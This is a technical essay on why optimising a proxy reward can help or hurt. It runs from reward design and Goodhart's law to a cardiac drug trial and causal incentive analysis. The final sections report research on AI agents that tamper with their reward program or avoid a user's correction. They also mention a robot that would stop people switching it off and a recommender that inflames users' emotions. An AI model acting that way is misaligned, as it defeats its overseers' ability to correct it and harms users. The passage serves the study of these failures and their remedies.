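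Shang and colleagues tested the idea of stalling with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They added two requirements to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. The true reward was 1 for meeting both requirements and 0 otherwise. The proxy gave half a point for each. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, the proxy could lead it to learn only that one, while training on the true reward taught it both. When the requirements were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

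In some other cases, with pairs of very unequal requirements, the model quickly learned both from partial credit but failed to learn them from the true reward. An agent that rarely or never meets both requirements almost always gets a true reward of 0, which gives it almost no information. Partial credit can therefore either trap a model or help it start learning, and the starting probabilities alone don't predict which will happen. Shang and colleagues also cite Sun and colleagues, who got better results on tasks the model almost never solved at first by starting with partial credit and later giving only full credit.

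A second experiment tested whether ignoring benign errors makes it easier to choose a reward model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as the true reward. Engineers usually judge a reward model by how often it gives the highest score to the best of two or more answers. The new measure does not penalise a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the language model's current average. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than the standard measure did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so it leaves most of the variation between reward models unexplained.

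### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

So far the proxy's errors happened to suit the agent. A designer can also look for such a proxy deliberately. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set this out as a search for the best reward to give a particular agent, with evolution as the model. Reproductive success plays the part of the true reward, and the pleasures that evolution built into animals, such as eating and exploring, play the part of the proxy. In symbols, the designer looks for

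$$P^* = \arg\max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{true reward when the agent optimises } P\right]$$

where the average covers all the environments the agent might face. This is the optimal-reward problem. The true reward is itself one of the candidates, so the best candidate can't do worse than R. It does better whenever some other reward suits the agent's limits.

In an example from *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, a simulated bird lives on a grid of three corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. The bird can see the worm only when they are on the same square. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The true reward is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

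The bird learns a model of its world and plans perfectly with it, but the model is built as if what the bird currently sees were the complete state of the world. It therefore leaves out which corridors the bird has already checked, and it wrongly predicts food where the bird has found food before. The candidate proxies combine a reward for eating with a reward for doing something the bird has not done recently on its current square. The best one gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty 0.989.

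| What the bird optimises | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 60.5 |
| True reward | 1.1 |
| Best proxy | 408.7 |

A bird that optimises the true reward usually gets stuck, while one that optimises the novelty reward keeps moving from corridor to corridor. With random moves as the base policy, f is undefined, because optimising the true reward earns the bird less true reward than moving randomly. If the base were zero worms, f would be 376.

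Singh and colleagues contrast this with reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Shaping would not be enough here, because the best policy for the true reward under the bird's faulty model gets stuck. The bird needs a reason to keep exploring throughout its life.

The search itself can take a lot of computation. In another of their experiments, Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions by simulating the agent's life and counting how much it ate. A designer who can do this can already measure the true reward, whereas designers usually use a proxy because the true reward is too hard to specify or measure. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe the early results as "weak mitigation" of limited computing power, because they show only that better rewards exist.

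A designer may not need to search for a new proxy in every environment. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tuned a proxy in a world with a dark room, where the bird couldn't tell its exact position, then used it in a world where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. The proxy penalised going to places where the bird's model made errors. In the fan world, the bird ate 0.078 worms per step with this proxy, compared with 0.081 with a proxy tuned in that world and 0.034 when it optimised the true reward. The two worlds were similar, though, since the best policy in both was to go the long way round.

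### Removing the agent's limits

In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues varied how far ahead the bird could plan. This time it could see the worm from anywhere, but it considered only the next d steps. If the worm was more than d steps away, every plan earned the same true reward of zero, so the bird moved at random. A novelty reward made it explore systematically until the worm came within range.

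Sorg and colleagues searched for the best proxy separately at each planning depth. At a depth of 0, the bird didn't plan at all, so the reward made no difference. At intermediate depths, the best proxy helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. No worm was more than 8 steps from being eaten, so at a depth of 8 the bird could always plan its way to the food. From that depth on, the true reward led to the best possible behaviour, so no proxy could improve on it.

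Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds in general, and that a designer has less to gain from a proxy as the agent becomes less limited. This follows from the definition of f for an agent that can find the best of all possible policies. It is less certain for partly limited agents, and the benefit need not shrink steadily, since in this experiment it first grew with planning depth and then disappeared.

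The bird got a newly chosen proxy at each depth, and the candidates always included the true reward. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a designer keeps one proxy and the agent becomes more capable. Pan and colleagues tested this, and the true reward fell for several of their proxies.

The proxy that helped the bird eat 408.7 worms could have the same problem. It gives a reward of 0.147 for eating, 0.49 for repeating an action after two steps and 0.89 for repeating one after ten. Waiting ten steps instead of two adds 0.40, which is more than the reward for eating. A bird that planned perfectly for this proxy might therefore pass up a meal to do something it had not done for a while.

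## How the proxy's causal link to reward decides whether acting on it helps

Whether an agent gains true reward by acting on a proxy depends on why the two were correlated. The proxy may cause the reward, the reward may cause the proxy, or something else may cause both. The correlation r can be close to 1 in all three cases, while the fraction captured, f, can be 1, 0 or negative.

### Five causal links

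In the models below, every variable averages zero under the base policy. U is a background cause with a standard deviation of 1, and e, e₁ and e₂ are independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent can set one variable to any value between −1 and 1. Changing a cause of the proxy moves the proxy by half as much, so the agent sets the proxy directly when it can.

**The proxy causes the reward.** A gardener wants plants to grow and measures soil moisture, which depends on how far the tap is open. Wetter soil makes the plants grow, so f is 1 whether the gardener wets the soil by hand or opens the tap.

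**The reward causes the proxy.** A tenant wants a warm room and looks at the thermometer. If the tenant holds a lighter under the thermometer, the reading rises but the room stays cold, so f = 0. If the thermometer is out of reach, the tenant has to heat the room to raise the reading, so f = 1.

**The proxy and the reward share a cause.** Skill raises both an applicant's test score and their later job performance. An applicant who obtains the answers raises only the score, so f = 0. If the applicant can only practise the skill, f = 1. The pupil's exam has the same structure, with study as the shared cause.

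**The proxy and the reward share a cause, and the proxy harms the reward.** Good food gives a restaurant a long queue and a high profit, but the queue itself puts some customers off. If the owner lengthens the queue by serving slowly, profit falls by ½. Improving the food instead would have raised profit by ¾, so f = −0.67.

**The action affects the reward by a second path.** *Constructing Goodhart* points out that the value of the nails in the Soviet nail factory depends on their number, size and strength, and the manager's count measures only the first. Making more nails of the usual size raises the value. But if the manager can change only the mould, shrinking it by one unit (A = 1) raises the count by ½ and lowers the value by ½. A manager who cared about value would have enlarged the mould and gained ½, so f = −1.

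| Causal link | Model | r | f if the agent can set P | f if it can act only further upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy causes reward | P = ½U, R = P + e | 0.981 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward causes proxy | P = ½(R + e) | 0.995 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared cause | P = ½(U + e₁), R = U + e₂ | 0.990 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared cause, harmful proxy | P = ½(U + e₁), R = U − ½P + e₂ | 0.982 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Second path | P = ½(U + A), R = P − A + e | 0.981 | 1 | −1 |

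In the second row R has a standard deviation of 1, and in the last row A is always zero under the base policy because nobody has changed the mould.

Every value of f in the table comes from one rule. Let τ_P(j) be the change in P when the agent raises variable j by one unit, and τ_R(j) the change in R. To find either, multiply the weights along each route of arrows that starts at j, then add up the routes. The mould, for example, has an effect on R of ½ through the nail count and −1 through nail size, which makes −½. The agent picks the variable k with the largest effect on P. In these models every effect on P is positive, so

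$$f = \frac{\tau_R(k)}{\max_j |\tau_R(j)|}$$

The correlation doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose shrinking the mould lowers the value by s, instead of by 1, through its effect on nail size. The total effect on R is then ½ − s, so f is 1 if s is below ½ and −1 if s is above ½. The correlation is 0.981 for every s, since it comes from a time when nobody changed the mould.

A line fitted to past data doesn't show whether acting on the proxy will help, either. In the shared-cause model, job performance rises by 1.98 for each extra unit of test score among ordinary applicants. The line predicts well for an employer choosing between these applicants, whose f would equal r, or 0.99, because the scores are normally distributed. But it also predicts that an applicant who uses stolen answers to raise their score by one unit will be 1.98 better at the job, when the answers don't affect job performance.

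A proxy that causes the reward can still fail if the agent has to choose between having more of the cause and letting it take effect. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent can reach a goal from the state just before it. Only the goal gives true reward, M, but the proxy also assigns M/20 to the earlier state. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If that takes 1,000 steps, for example, going for the goal earns roughly M/1,000 in proxy reward per step, while waiting beside it earns M/20. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore waits forever and gets no true reward.

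### Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds:

- **Regressional:** choosing options with a high proxy score also means choosing options with a large error, as in best-of-n sampling. This happens with every inexact proxy.
- **Extremal:** very high proxy scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship doesn't hold. The designers may have fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases, or the process itself may change. Wind gauges, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for.
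- **Causal:** the regulator, meaning whoever is using the proxy to pursue the goal, intervenes on a variable and so changes the relationship.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals makes the relationship collapse.

The causal kind has three forms, which depend on where the regulator intervenes. In *metric manipulation*, the regulator sets the proxy itself, as when a teacher alters grades. In an *intermediary intervention*, the regulator sets a variable through which the goal affects the proxy. If a room warms its wall and the wall warms the thermometer, the tenant could heat just the patch of wall behind the thermometer. This raises the reading but leaves the room cold, so f is 0 even though the wall is upstream of the proxy. To gain true reward by raising the proxy, the agent has to act on something upstream of both.

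In a *shared cause intervention*, the regulator sets a variable that affects both the proxy and the true reward. Suppose scores on two school tests are correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains all the pupils in test-taking, both sets of scores change, and the correlation between them probably falls because the remaining differences have other causes. In the shared-cause model, setting U to 1 for everyone reduces the correlation between P and R from 0.99 to 0, because only the independent errors still vary. Yet it also achieves the largest possible gain in true reward, so f = 1. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the outcome need not be worse. However, the proxy is no longer useful for further selection.

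An agent can produce a causal Goodhart effect even when it understands the causal graph correctly. Someone who builds windmills where a wind-speed model recommends them may know that a large number of windmills will slow the wind. Mistakes about the graph also don't always produce the effect. An employer who wrongly thinks that high test scores cause good work, but only uses the test to choose between applicants, will at worst make the regressional or extremal problem worse.

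Adversarial effects can happen without anyone changing a variable. Suppose a recruitment agency wants its friends to get a job and draws up the shortlist for an employer who will hire whoever interviews best. It shortlists friends who interview well and strangers who interview badly. Half the shortlist may be strangers, but the employer will still choose a friend. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, the employer's proxy is the goal plus X, and the agency selects for its own goal multiplied by X. Here, X would be interview skill.

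When the regulator pays an agent according to the proxy, they call the result a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras. The agent finds a cause of the proxy that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose it, and changes that cause. Cobra breeding, the pupil's test tricks and the nail mould all fit this description. In *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, Fronsdal (2024) objects that the adversarial kind doesn't belong beside the other three, since an adversary can use any of them. He instead treats it as a way the others come about. He also splits the causal kind by whether the agent or something else changed the environment.

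### A dog and a barometer

Ashton (2021), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether standard learning algorithms learn to manipulate a metric. A simulated dog decides when to go for a walk and whether to wear a coat. It gets 8 points for going out in the sun without a coat and 4 for going out in the rain with one, and it loses 8 for the wrong choice of coat in either weather. It also loses 1 point for each step it waits. High air pressure brings sun 90 per cent of the time, low pressure brings rain 90 per cent of the time, and the dog's barometer shows the pressure correctly 90 per cent of the time. The dog can also press a button that sets the barometer's reading to high without affecting the weather.

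In the first experiment, the pressure at each step was independent of the pressure before, so the best strategy was to wait until the barometer read high by itself and then go out without a coat. Ashton trained two algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each. A2C found this strategy every time and averaged 4.15 points. DQN learned every time to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat, and it averaged 2.05. By my calculation, a dog that never waited and used the first reading to decide whether to wear a coat would average 3.48. With that as the base policy and the high reading as the proxy, f is about −2 for DQN.

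DQN learns from a store of past experiences. Ashton suggests that DQN went wrong because the store didn't record whether the dog had just pressed the button, so real high readings and forced ones looked alike. A2C learns only from the policy it is currently following. When the dog could see the pressure itself, DQN found the best strategy in all ten runs.

Both algorithms trained on the true reward, so DQN's error came from what it learned about the barometer, not from the reward it received. Ashton also concedes that letting the dog remember its past actions might solve the problem. The result is therefore a warning about agents with missing information, and testing two algorithms on their default settings gives little evidence of how common the mistake is.

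### Mistakes about the causal graph

Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong, builds on earlier causal diagrams of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy causes the target, is caused by it or shares a cause with it. He sorts the mistakes people make about such diagrams into three types.

An error of *structure* is a missing or false arrow, such as the arrow from the barometer to the weather that DQN appears to have learned. In an error of *function*, the arrow is right but the agent is wrong about the size or shape of the effect. For example, money may well make people happier, but someone who assumes that happiness is proportional to money will keep earning more long after it has stopped making them happier. An error of *randomness* is a wrong belief about chance. This is harmless if the random part is added to the reward, because the best action stays the same, but it can be serious if the random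 part multiplies the action. Suppose each unit of a bet wins 1 with a probability of 95 per cent and loses 30 otherwise. The average result is a loss of 0.55, but someone who thinks the chance of losing is 1 per cent expects to gain 0.69 and will bet as much as possible.

Any of these errors can arise because the agent learned the wrong thing, because the world changed before the agent acted, or because the agent's own action changed the relationship. The last is impossible if the causal diagram is complete, since setting a variable can't change the arrows out of it. If an action seems to change those arrows, the diagram is missing something.

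Mateusz maps the older categories onto his own. Causal Goodhart becomes an error of structure, extremal Goodhart an error of function, and adversarial Goodhart a case where the environment changed after the agent learned about it. Regressional Goodhart becomes a direct arrow from the action to the measurement that bypasses the target. I think this last mapping leaves out the simplest case. An employer who picks the highest of eight noisy test scores will tend to pick a lucky applicant, even though the employer did nothing to affect anyone's luck.

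Mateusz also claims that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding causal relationships. This seems to contradict the windmill example because he defines failure differently from Manheim and Garrabrant. He counts only disappointing results that would have led the agent to choose differently had it known, while they count any collapse of the relationship between proxy and reward. His claim also applies only to agents that want the true reward. A pupil who wants marks and learns test tricks to get them, for example, hasn't misunderstood how the exam works.

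Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, conclude that when a system learns without taking the world's causal structure into account, its proxy becomes misaligned with the true goal. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, in which a further factor affects the variables; "mirror confounding", which is new; and a "cascading" structure, adapted from earlier work. Each has a true goal, a proxy, covariates (the inputs from which the system learns) and, in some cases, hidden variables. The covariates are the main addition to the two-variable models above, and they matter because a learned proxy can pick up a misleading correlation from any of its inputs.

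*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much confounding can matter. It tests three reward model designs on data where the prompt type was correlated with the objective behind the preferences. When the prompt type completely determined the objective, all three designs did well on new examples with the usual pairing, but their accuracy on examples with the opposite pairing was just under 55 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of the unusual pairings. A design that kept the representation of the text separate from the prediction for each objective also did better than the basic one, but it couldn't make up for training data with no unusual pairings at all.

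### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers use a surrogate endpoint, or marker, as a proxy when the real outcome, such as survival, takes too long to observe. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can have a negative effect on the outcome even when it has a positive effect on the marker and the marker has a positive effect on the outcome. They named this the surrogate paradox. It can occur even with markers that meet the formal criteria statisticians had proposed earlier.

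*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger:

- Might the treatment harm the patient by a route that bypasses the marker?
- Might the marker and the outcome be associated only because of a confounder?
- Might the treatment change the marker in different people from those in whom the marker affects the outcome?

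The nail mould is an example of the first problem, and the stolen test answers are one of the second. The third is new, because the models so far had the same effects for everyone. Suppose a drug raises the marker by 3 in half the patients, and each unit of the marker shortens these patients' lives by a month. In the other half, the drug lowers the marker by 1, and each unit lengthens life by three months. On average, the drug raises the marker by 1, and a unit of the marker adds a month of life. Yet every patient who takes the drug loses three months of life.

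Positive averages are therefore not enough. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three stronger conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox. Write P₁ and R₁ for a patient's marker and outcome with the treatment, and P₀ and R₀ for the same without it, with higher values being better. For all values p and x:

1. Pr(R₁ > x | P₁ = p) and Pr(R₀ > x | P₀ = p) both increase with p.
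2. Pr(P₁ > p) ≥ Pr(P₀ > p).
3. Pr(R₁ > x | P₁ = p) ≥ Pr(R₀ > x | P₀ = p).

In the proof, we first give untreated patients the markers that treated patients would have, but keep the untreated relationship between marker and outcome. By condition 2 the markers shift upwards, and by condition 1 the outcomes get no worse. We then switch to the treated relationship. By condition 3, patients with a given marker do at least as well as before, so the treatment can't be harmful on average.

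The drug that shortens every life by three months can fail condition 2. If all untreated patients have markers between 9.5 and 10.5, half the treated patients end up below that range. The mould and the restaurant queue both fail condition 3. A restaurant whose queue is long because the owner serves slowly earns less than one whose queue is equally long because the food is good.

Condition 3 is hard to check in practice because it requires outcomes for treated patients, and researchers use a marker to avoid waiting for those outcomes. They can check it in an earlier trial, but must then assume that the relationship also holds for the new treatment or the new patients. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that can be tested because they involve only observed data. Even a treatment that helps on average may harm some people whose markers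 improve. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts that Ma and colleagues derived limits on how large a share of patients could be harmed in this way.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra, early heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These can develop into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a test of the hypothesis that suppressing the extra beats would improve survival.

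Twenty-seven clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to the registry record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The patients had had a heart attack between 6 days and 2 years earlier and had at least 6 extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient, and only patients who responded were randomised to a drug or a placebo, without they or their doctors knowing which. The researchers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because too many patients taking them had died. The deaths after an average of 10 months were as follows, with the causes from the Heart Rhythm Society's copy of *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

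| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs therefore raised the death rate from 3.5 to 8.3 per cent. The researchers continued testing a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial that aimed to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. In August 1991 they stopped that trial early too, again because of excess deaths.

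A smaller trial of a related drug, lorcainide, had a similar result. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients on the drug had died by the sixth week, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients with heart recordings that week, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent. Only patients who lived long enough could be recorded, so the arrhythmia figures may also overstate how well the drug suppressed arrhythmias.

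The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is good evidence that a treatment can improve a plausible marker and kill patients, since randomisation rules out the explanation that the treated patients were simply sicker. It also narrows down the causal graph. If extra beats were merely a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have left the two groups with similar death rates. The drugs must have caused deaths in some other way. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes them to scar tissue and to parts of the heart that were still short of blood. But we can't tell from the death counts whether suppressing the extra beats was itself useful, useless or harmful, because the drugs also had these other effects.

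The trial doesn't give a single value of f either, because f depends on how many patients were already taking the drugs. If nobody was, the best policy was to continue not treating anyone, so there was no gain to capture and f is undefined. If doctors had been treating half the patients, treating everyone would have added 2.4 deaths per 100 patients and treating no one would have prevented 2.4, so f would be −1. The proxy failed without extreme optimisation pressure, such as best-of-n with thousands of samples. Doctors gave ordinary patients one of a few drugs, and the harm appeared within months.

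Philosophers disagree about the broader lesson. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Howick uses the case to argue that statistical evidence is better than reasoning from mechanisms, while Holman thinks it mainly illustrates the influence of drug companies' money on research. The medical lesson is also narrower than later guidelines assumed. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the result from people who had had heart attacks to people with different heart conditions, without direct data on them. If these patients lack the scar tissue that made the drug dangerous, the second path could be weak or absent. But without that data, nobody can assume the drug is safe for them.

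## Which variables an agent has reason to act on

The doctors in the arrhythmia trial suppressed extra heartbeats because they expected this to keep patients alive. Any agent with a fixed objective has the same kind of reason to act on a variable if it can change the variable and the variable affects its objective. A causal graph shows which variables meet both conditions.

### Testing for a control incentive

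*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out which variables an agent has reason to act on. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are decisions, which the agent chooses, and others are utilities, which it maximises. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence over X makes a difference to its utility. To check this, let the agent make its best decision, but give X alone the value it would have had under some other decision d. The agent has the incentive if its expected utility changes:

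$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{X_d}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}\left[U\right]$$

An incentive to change a variable X must hold for every optimal policy, given what the agent knows. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. The agent needs the part of the path before X to change X, and the part after X for that change to affect the utility.

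A pupil chooses how much to study, S, and how much to use test tricks, C. Knowledge is K = S, and the exam score is E = S + C. Which variables the pupil has reason to act on depends on whether the utility is K or E.

| Variable | Incentive if the utility is the exam score | Incentive if the utility is knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Study, S | Yes | Yes |
| Test tricks, C | Yes | No |
| Knowledge, K | No | Yes |
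| Exam score, E | Yes | No |

The pupil who wanted the highest score chose S = C = 0.707 and gained 1.41 points. Keeping C alone at its usual level would have reduced the gain to 0.71, but keeping K alone at its usual level would not have changed it, because no arrow runs from K to E. A pupil who wants marks therefore has no reason to control their knowledge, even though it increases. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) has a similar example with gym clothes. Exercise makes people fitter and their clothes dirty, but nobody gets fitter by making the clothes dirty in some other way.

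If study raised the score only through knowledge, the path would run from S to K to E, and the pupil would then have a reason to learn the material as well as to use tricks.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same graphical test applies to intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been certain to cause that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were getting the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. A robot that fetches coffee intends every necessary step, which can include stopping people from switching it off. Intention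 depends on what the agent believes about the world, whereas a control incentive can also describe what would in fact raise the agent's utility.

An agent may also benefit from changing a variable that it can't influence. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. A user might click more if their original opinions were different, but the user held those opinions before seeing any posts, so the system has no control incentive on them. It does have a control incentive on the user's opinions after reading the posts. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, which gives the system a reason to show posts that stir up strong emotions.

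A designer can remove a control incentive by cutting either the path from the agent's action to the variable or the path from the variable to the reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues discuss a system that answers questions, such as what a share price will be next week. If investors act on the answer, the system can earn its reward by making its own predictions come true. In one proposal they analyse, the operator tosses a weighted coin. On heads, people read the answer, but the system's reward is zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the operator rewards the system for accuracy. The price therefore never affects the reward when the answer can affect the price.

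The test can rule out an incentive, but it can't show that one exists or how strong it is. For example, when the pupil had a fixed number of hours, a tiny change in the points for tricks decided whether they spent every hour on tricks or none, but the diagram is the same in both cases.

### When a few variables stand in for the whole goal

To compare variables, we need their total effects. Suppose a runner can change their sleep, training and diet. A unit of sleep adds 1 to the runner's speed directly and leads the runner to do one more unit of training. A unit of training adds 2, and a one-unit improvement in diet adds 1. Adding up the causal paths as before gives sleep a total effect of 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, compared with 2 for training and 1 for diet. Someone who looked only at direct effects would wrongly rank training above sleep.

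The runner can change the three variables by any amounts whose squares add up to at most 1. The largest gain in speed is then √(3² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 3.74. If the runner changes only some of the variables, the largest gain is the square root of the sum of those variables' squared effects.

| Variables the runner changes | Gain in speed | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 3.00 | 0.80 |
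| Sleep and training | 3.61 | 0.96 |
| Sleep, training and diet | 3.74 | 1 |
| Training and diet | 2.24 | 0.60 |

A runner who can change only two of the variables may therefore lose almost nothing, provided they are the right two. The same numbers apply to proxies. If a coach rewards sleep, the runner changes only sleep, even when able to change all three variables, and f is 0.80. If the coach rewards training instead, f is 0.94, because the runner increases training partly by sleeping more.

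A few variables can serve as a proxy for the goal because the effects are squared, so small ones count for very little. Ten more variables with total effects of 0.3 each would only lower sleep and training's share of the largest gain from 0.96 to 0.93. But if a hundred variables had equal effects, any two would capture only 0.14 of that gain.

The best variable to change depends on how much of a limited budget each change uses. If changing a variable by x uses cx² of a budget of 1, the most the runner can gain from that variable alone is its total effect divided by √c. If c is 9 for sleep and 1 for the others, sleep can add at most 1, and training becomes the best single choice, giving 0.82 of the largest possible gain. If each unit of change instead uses a fixed amount of the budget, the runner gains most by putting the whole budget into the variable with the largest total effect per unit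 of budget.

If each variable the runner changes carries a fixed penalty, the runner may do better by changing only some of them. With the original limit and a penalty of 0.5 per variable, the net gain is 2.50 from changing sleep alone, 2.61 from sleep and training, and 2.24 from all three.

An agent that doesn't know the effects has to learn them by trial. Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models*, study linear graphs where the agent can either leave each variable's usual mechanism alone or switch it to one alternative. With 10 variables, there are 1,024 combinations. For N variables and T rounds, they prove that the total reward their algorithms lose compared with always using the best combination grows roughly as

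$$d^{\,L+\frac{1}{2}}\sqrt{NT}$$

where d is the largest number of arrows at any variable and L is the length of the longest causal path. With d = 3, lengthening that path from 2 arrows to 5 makes the bound 27 times as large.

### Why setting more variables can be worse

The runner adjusted some variables and let the others respond. If a coach instead sets all three variables, extra sleep no longer leads to extra training. Only the direct effects of 1, 2 and 1 remain, so under the same limit the coach can add at most √6 ≈ 2.45 to the runner's speed. Changing sleep alone and letting training follow would have added 3.

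Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits*, show that setting more variables can be worse than setting fewer, even when there is no limit on how many the agent may set. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks from a list of options and learns how much reward each one gives on average. Here, the options are all the ways to set any group of variables, including setting none. The agent knows the causal graph, but not the size or shape of the effects.

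One of their examples works like a café where hot and cold days are equally likely. The cook sees the weather, and orders soup on cold days and ice cream on hot ones. The café serves whatever the cook ordered, and customers buy soup only on cold days and ice cream only on hot ones. Let U be 1 on a hot day, Z be 1 if the cook orders soup, X be 1 if the café serves soup, and Y be 1 if customers buy. Then

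$$Z = 1-U, \qquad X = Z, \qquad Y = 1 \text{ if } X \neq U \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

If the manager leaves the café alone, Y is always 1. If the manager can't see the weather and has the café always serve soup, or always serve ice cream, Y averages 0.5. Fixing the cook's order gives the same result. The menu causes sales, but it also carries information about the weather, which is lost when the manager sets the menu.

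Leaving every variable alone isn't always best, since the cook might have ordered the wrong food for the weather. Lee and Bareinboim therefore ask which groups of variables would be best to intervene on under at least one set of effects that fits the graph. For a chain from Z to X to Y, the answer depends on the hidden common causes.

| Variables that share a hidden cause | What could be best |
|---|---|
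| None | Set X |
| Z and Y (the café) | Set nothing, or set X |
| X and Y | Set Z, or set X |
| Z and Y, and also X and Y | Set nothing, set Z, or set X |

Setting both X and Z is never on the list, because Z can't affect Y once the agent has set X.

They also give a general method for finding these groups. It starts with the reward and keeps adding variables that share a hidden cause with something in the collection, as well as any variables through which those in the collection affect the reward. The collection's direct causes outside it form one group that could be worth setting. In the café, the weather links Y to Z, and Z affects Y through X, so the collection contains all three. It has no outside causes, which means setting nothing could be best. Repeating the process with the arrows into other variables removed gives the remaining groups.

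If no hidden cause links the reward to any variable upstream of it, the reward's direct causes are the only group of variables the agent needs to consider. This can simplify a problem greatly, as in an example from *Causal Bayesian Optimization* where the causal structure reduces a problem with 200 variables to one with 2 dimensions.

Lee and Bareinboim tested the method in simulations, averaging each result over 300 runs. In a chain where X and Y shared a hidden cause, the best option was to set Z to 0 and leave X alone. An agent that always set both could never choose this option. After 1,000 rounds it had lost 272 units of reward compared with always choosing the best option, while an agent that used their method had lost 16.

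In a larger graph, the method reduced 243 options to 16. After 10,000 rounds, the agent that used it had lost 91 units, compared with 1,469 for an agent that tried all the options and 2,785 for one that always set every variable. When there were no hidden common causes, the agent that set every variable eventually found the best option, though more slowly.

Which variables are worth setting can depend on which ones the agent is able to set. In the chain without hidden causes, Z isn't worth setting if the agent can set X, but it becomes useful if the agent can't. Lee and Bareinboim extend their analysis to such cases in *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables* (2018). The original method also leaves out the cost of each intervention, so it would reject Z even if Z were much cheaper to set than X and nearly as effective. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits*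 (2025) cites later work on causal bandits with a limited budget.

### When the score itself becomes a target

Designers usually draw the path to the reward through the task. The agent may also be able to affect whatever calculates the reward, such as a computer program or a teacher with a list of marks. For example, a pupil who can get into the school's records has a path to the exam score that bypasses both study and tricks.

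In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) apply the directed-path test to such cases. In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. The program switches to the correct reward if the agent passes the user. Two other squares let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. A reward-maximising agent makes the program reward both, then collects both.

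One remedy is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function, so that changing the program no longer makes those outcomes look better. However, the agent may then protect the current function, because a new one would change its later actions. In the example, it avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe a version that plans as if it would keep following its current reward function even if the program changed. This agent has no reason to change the program or to prevent the user from correcting it, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

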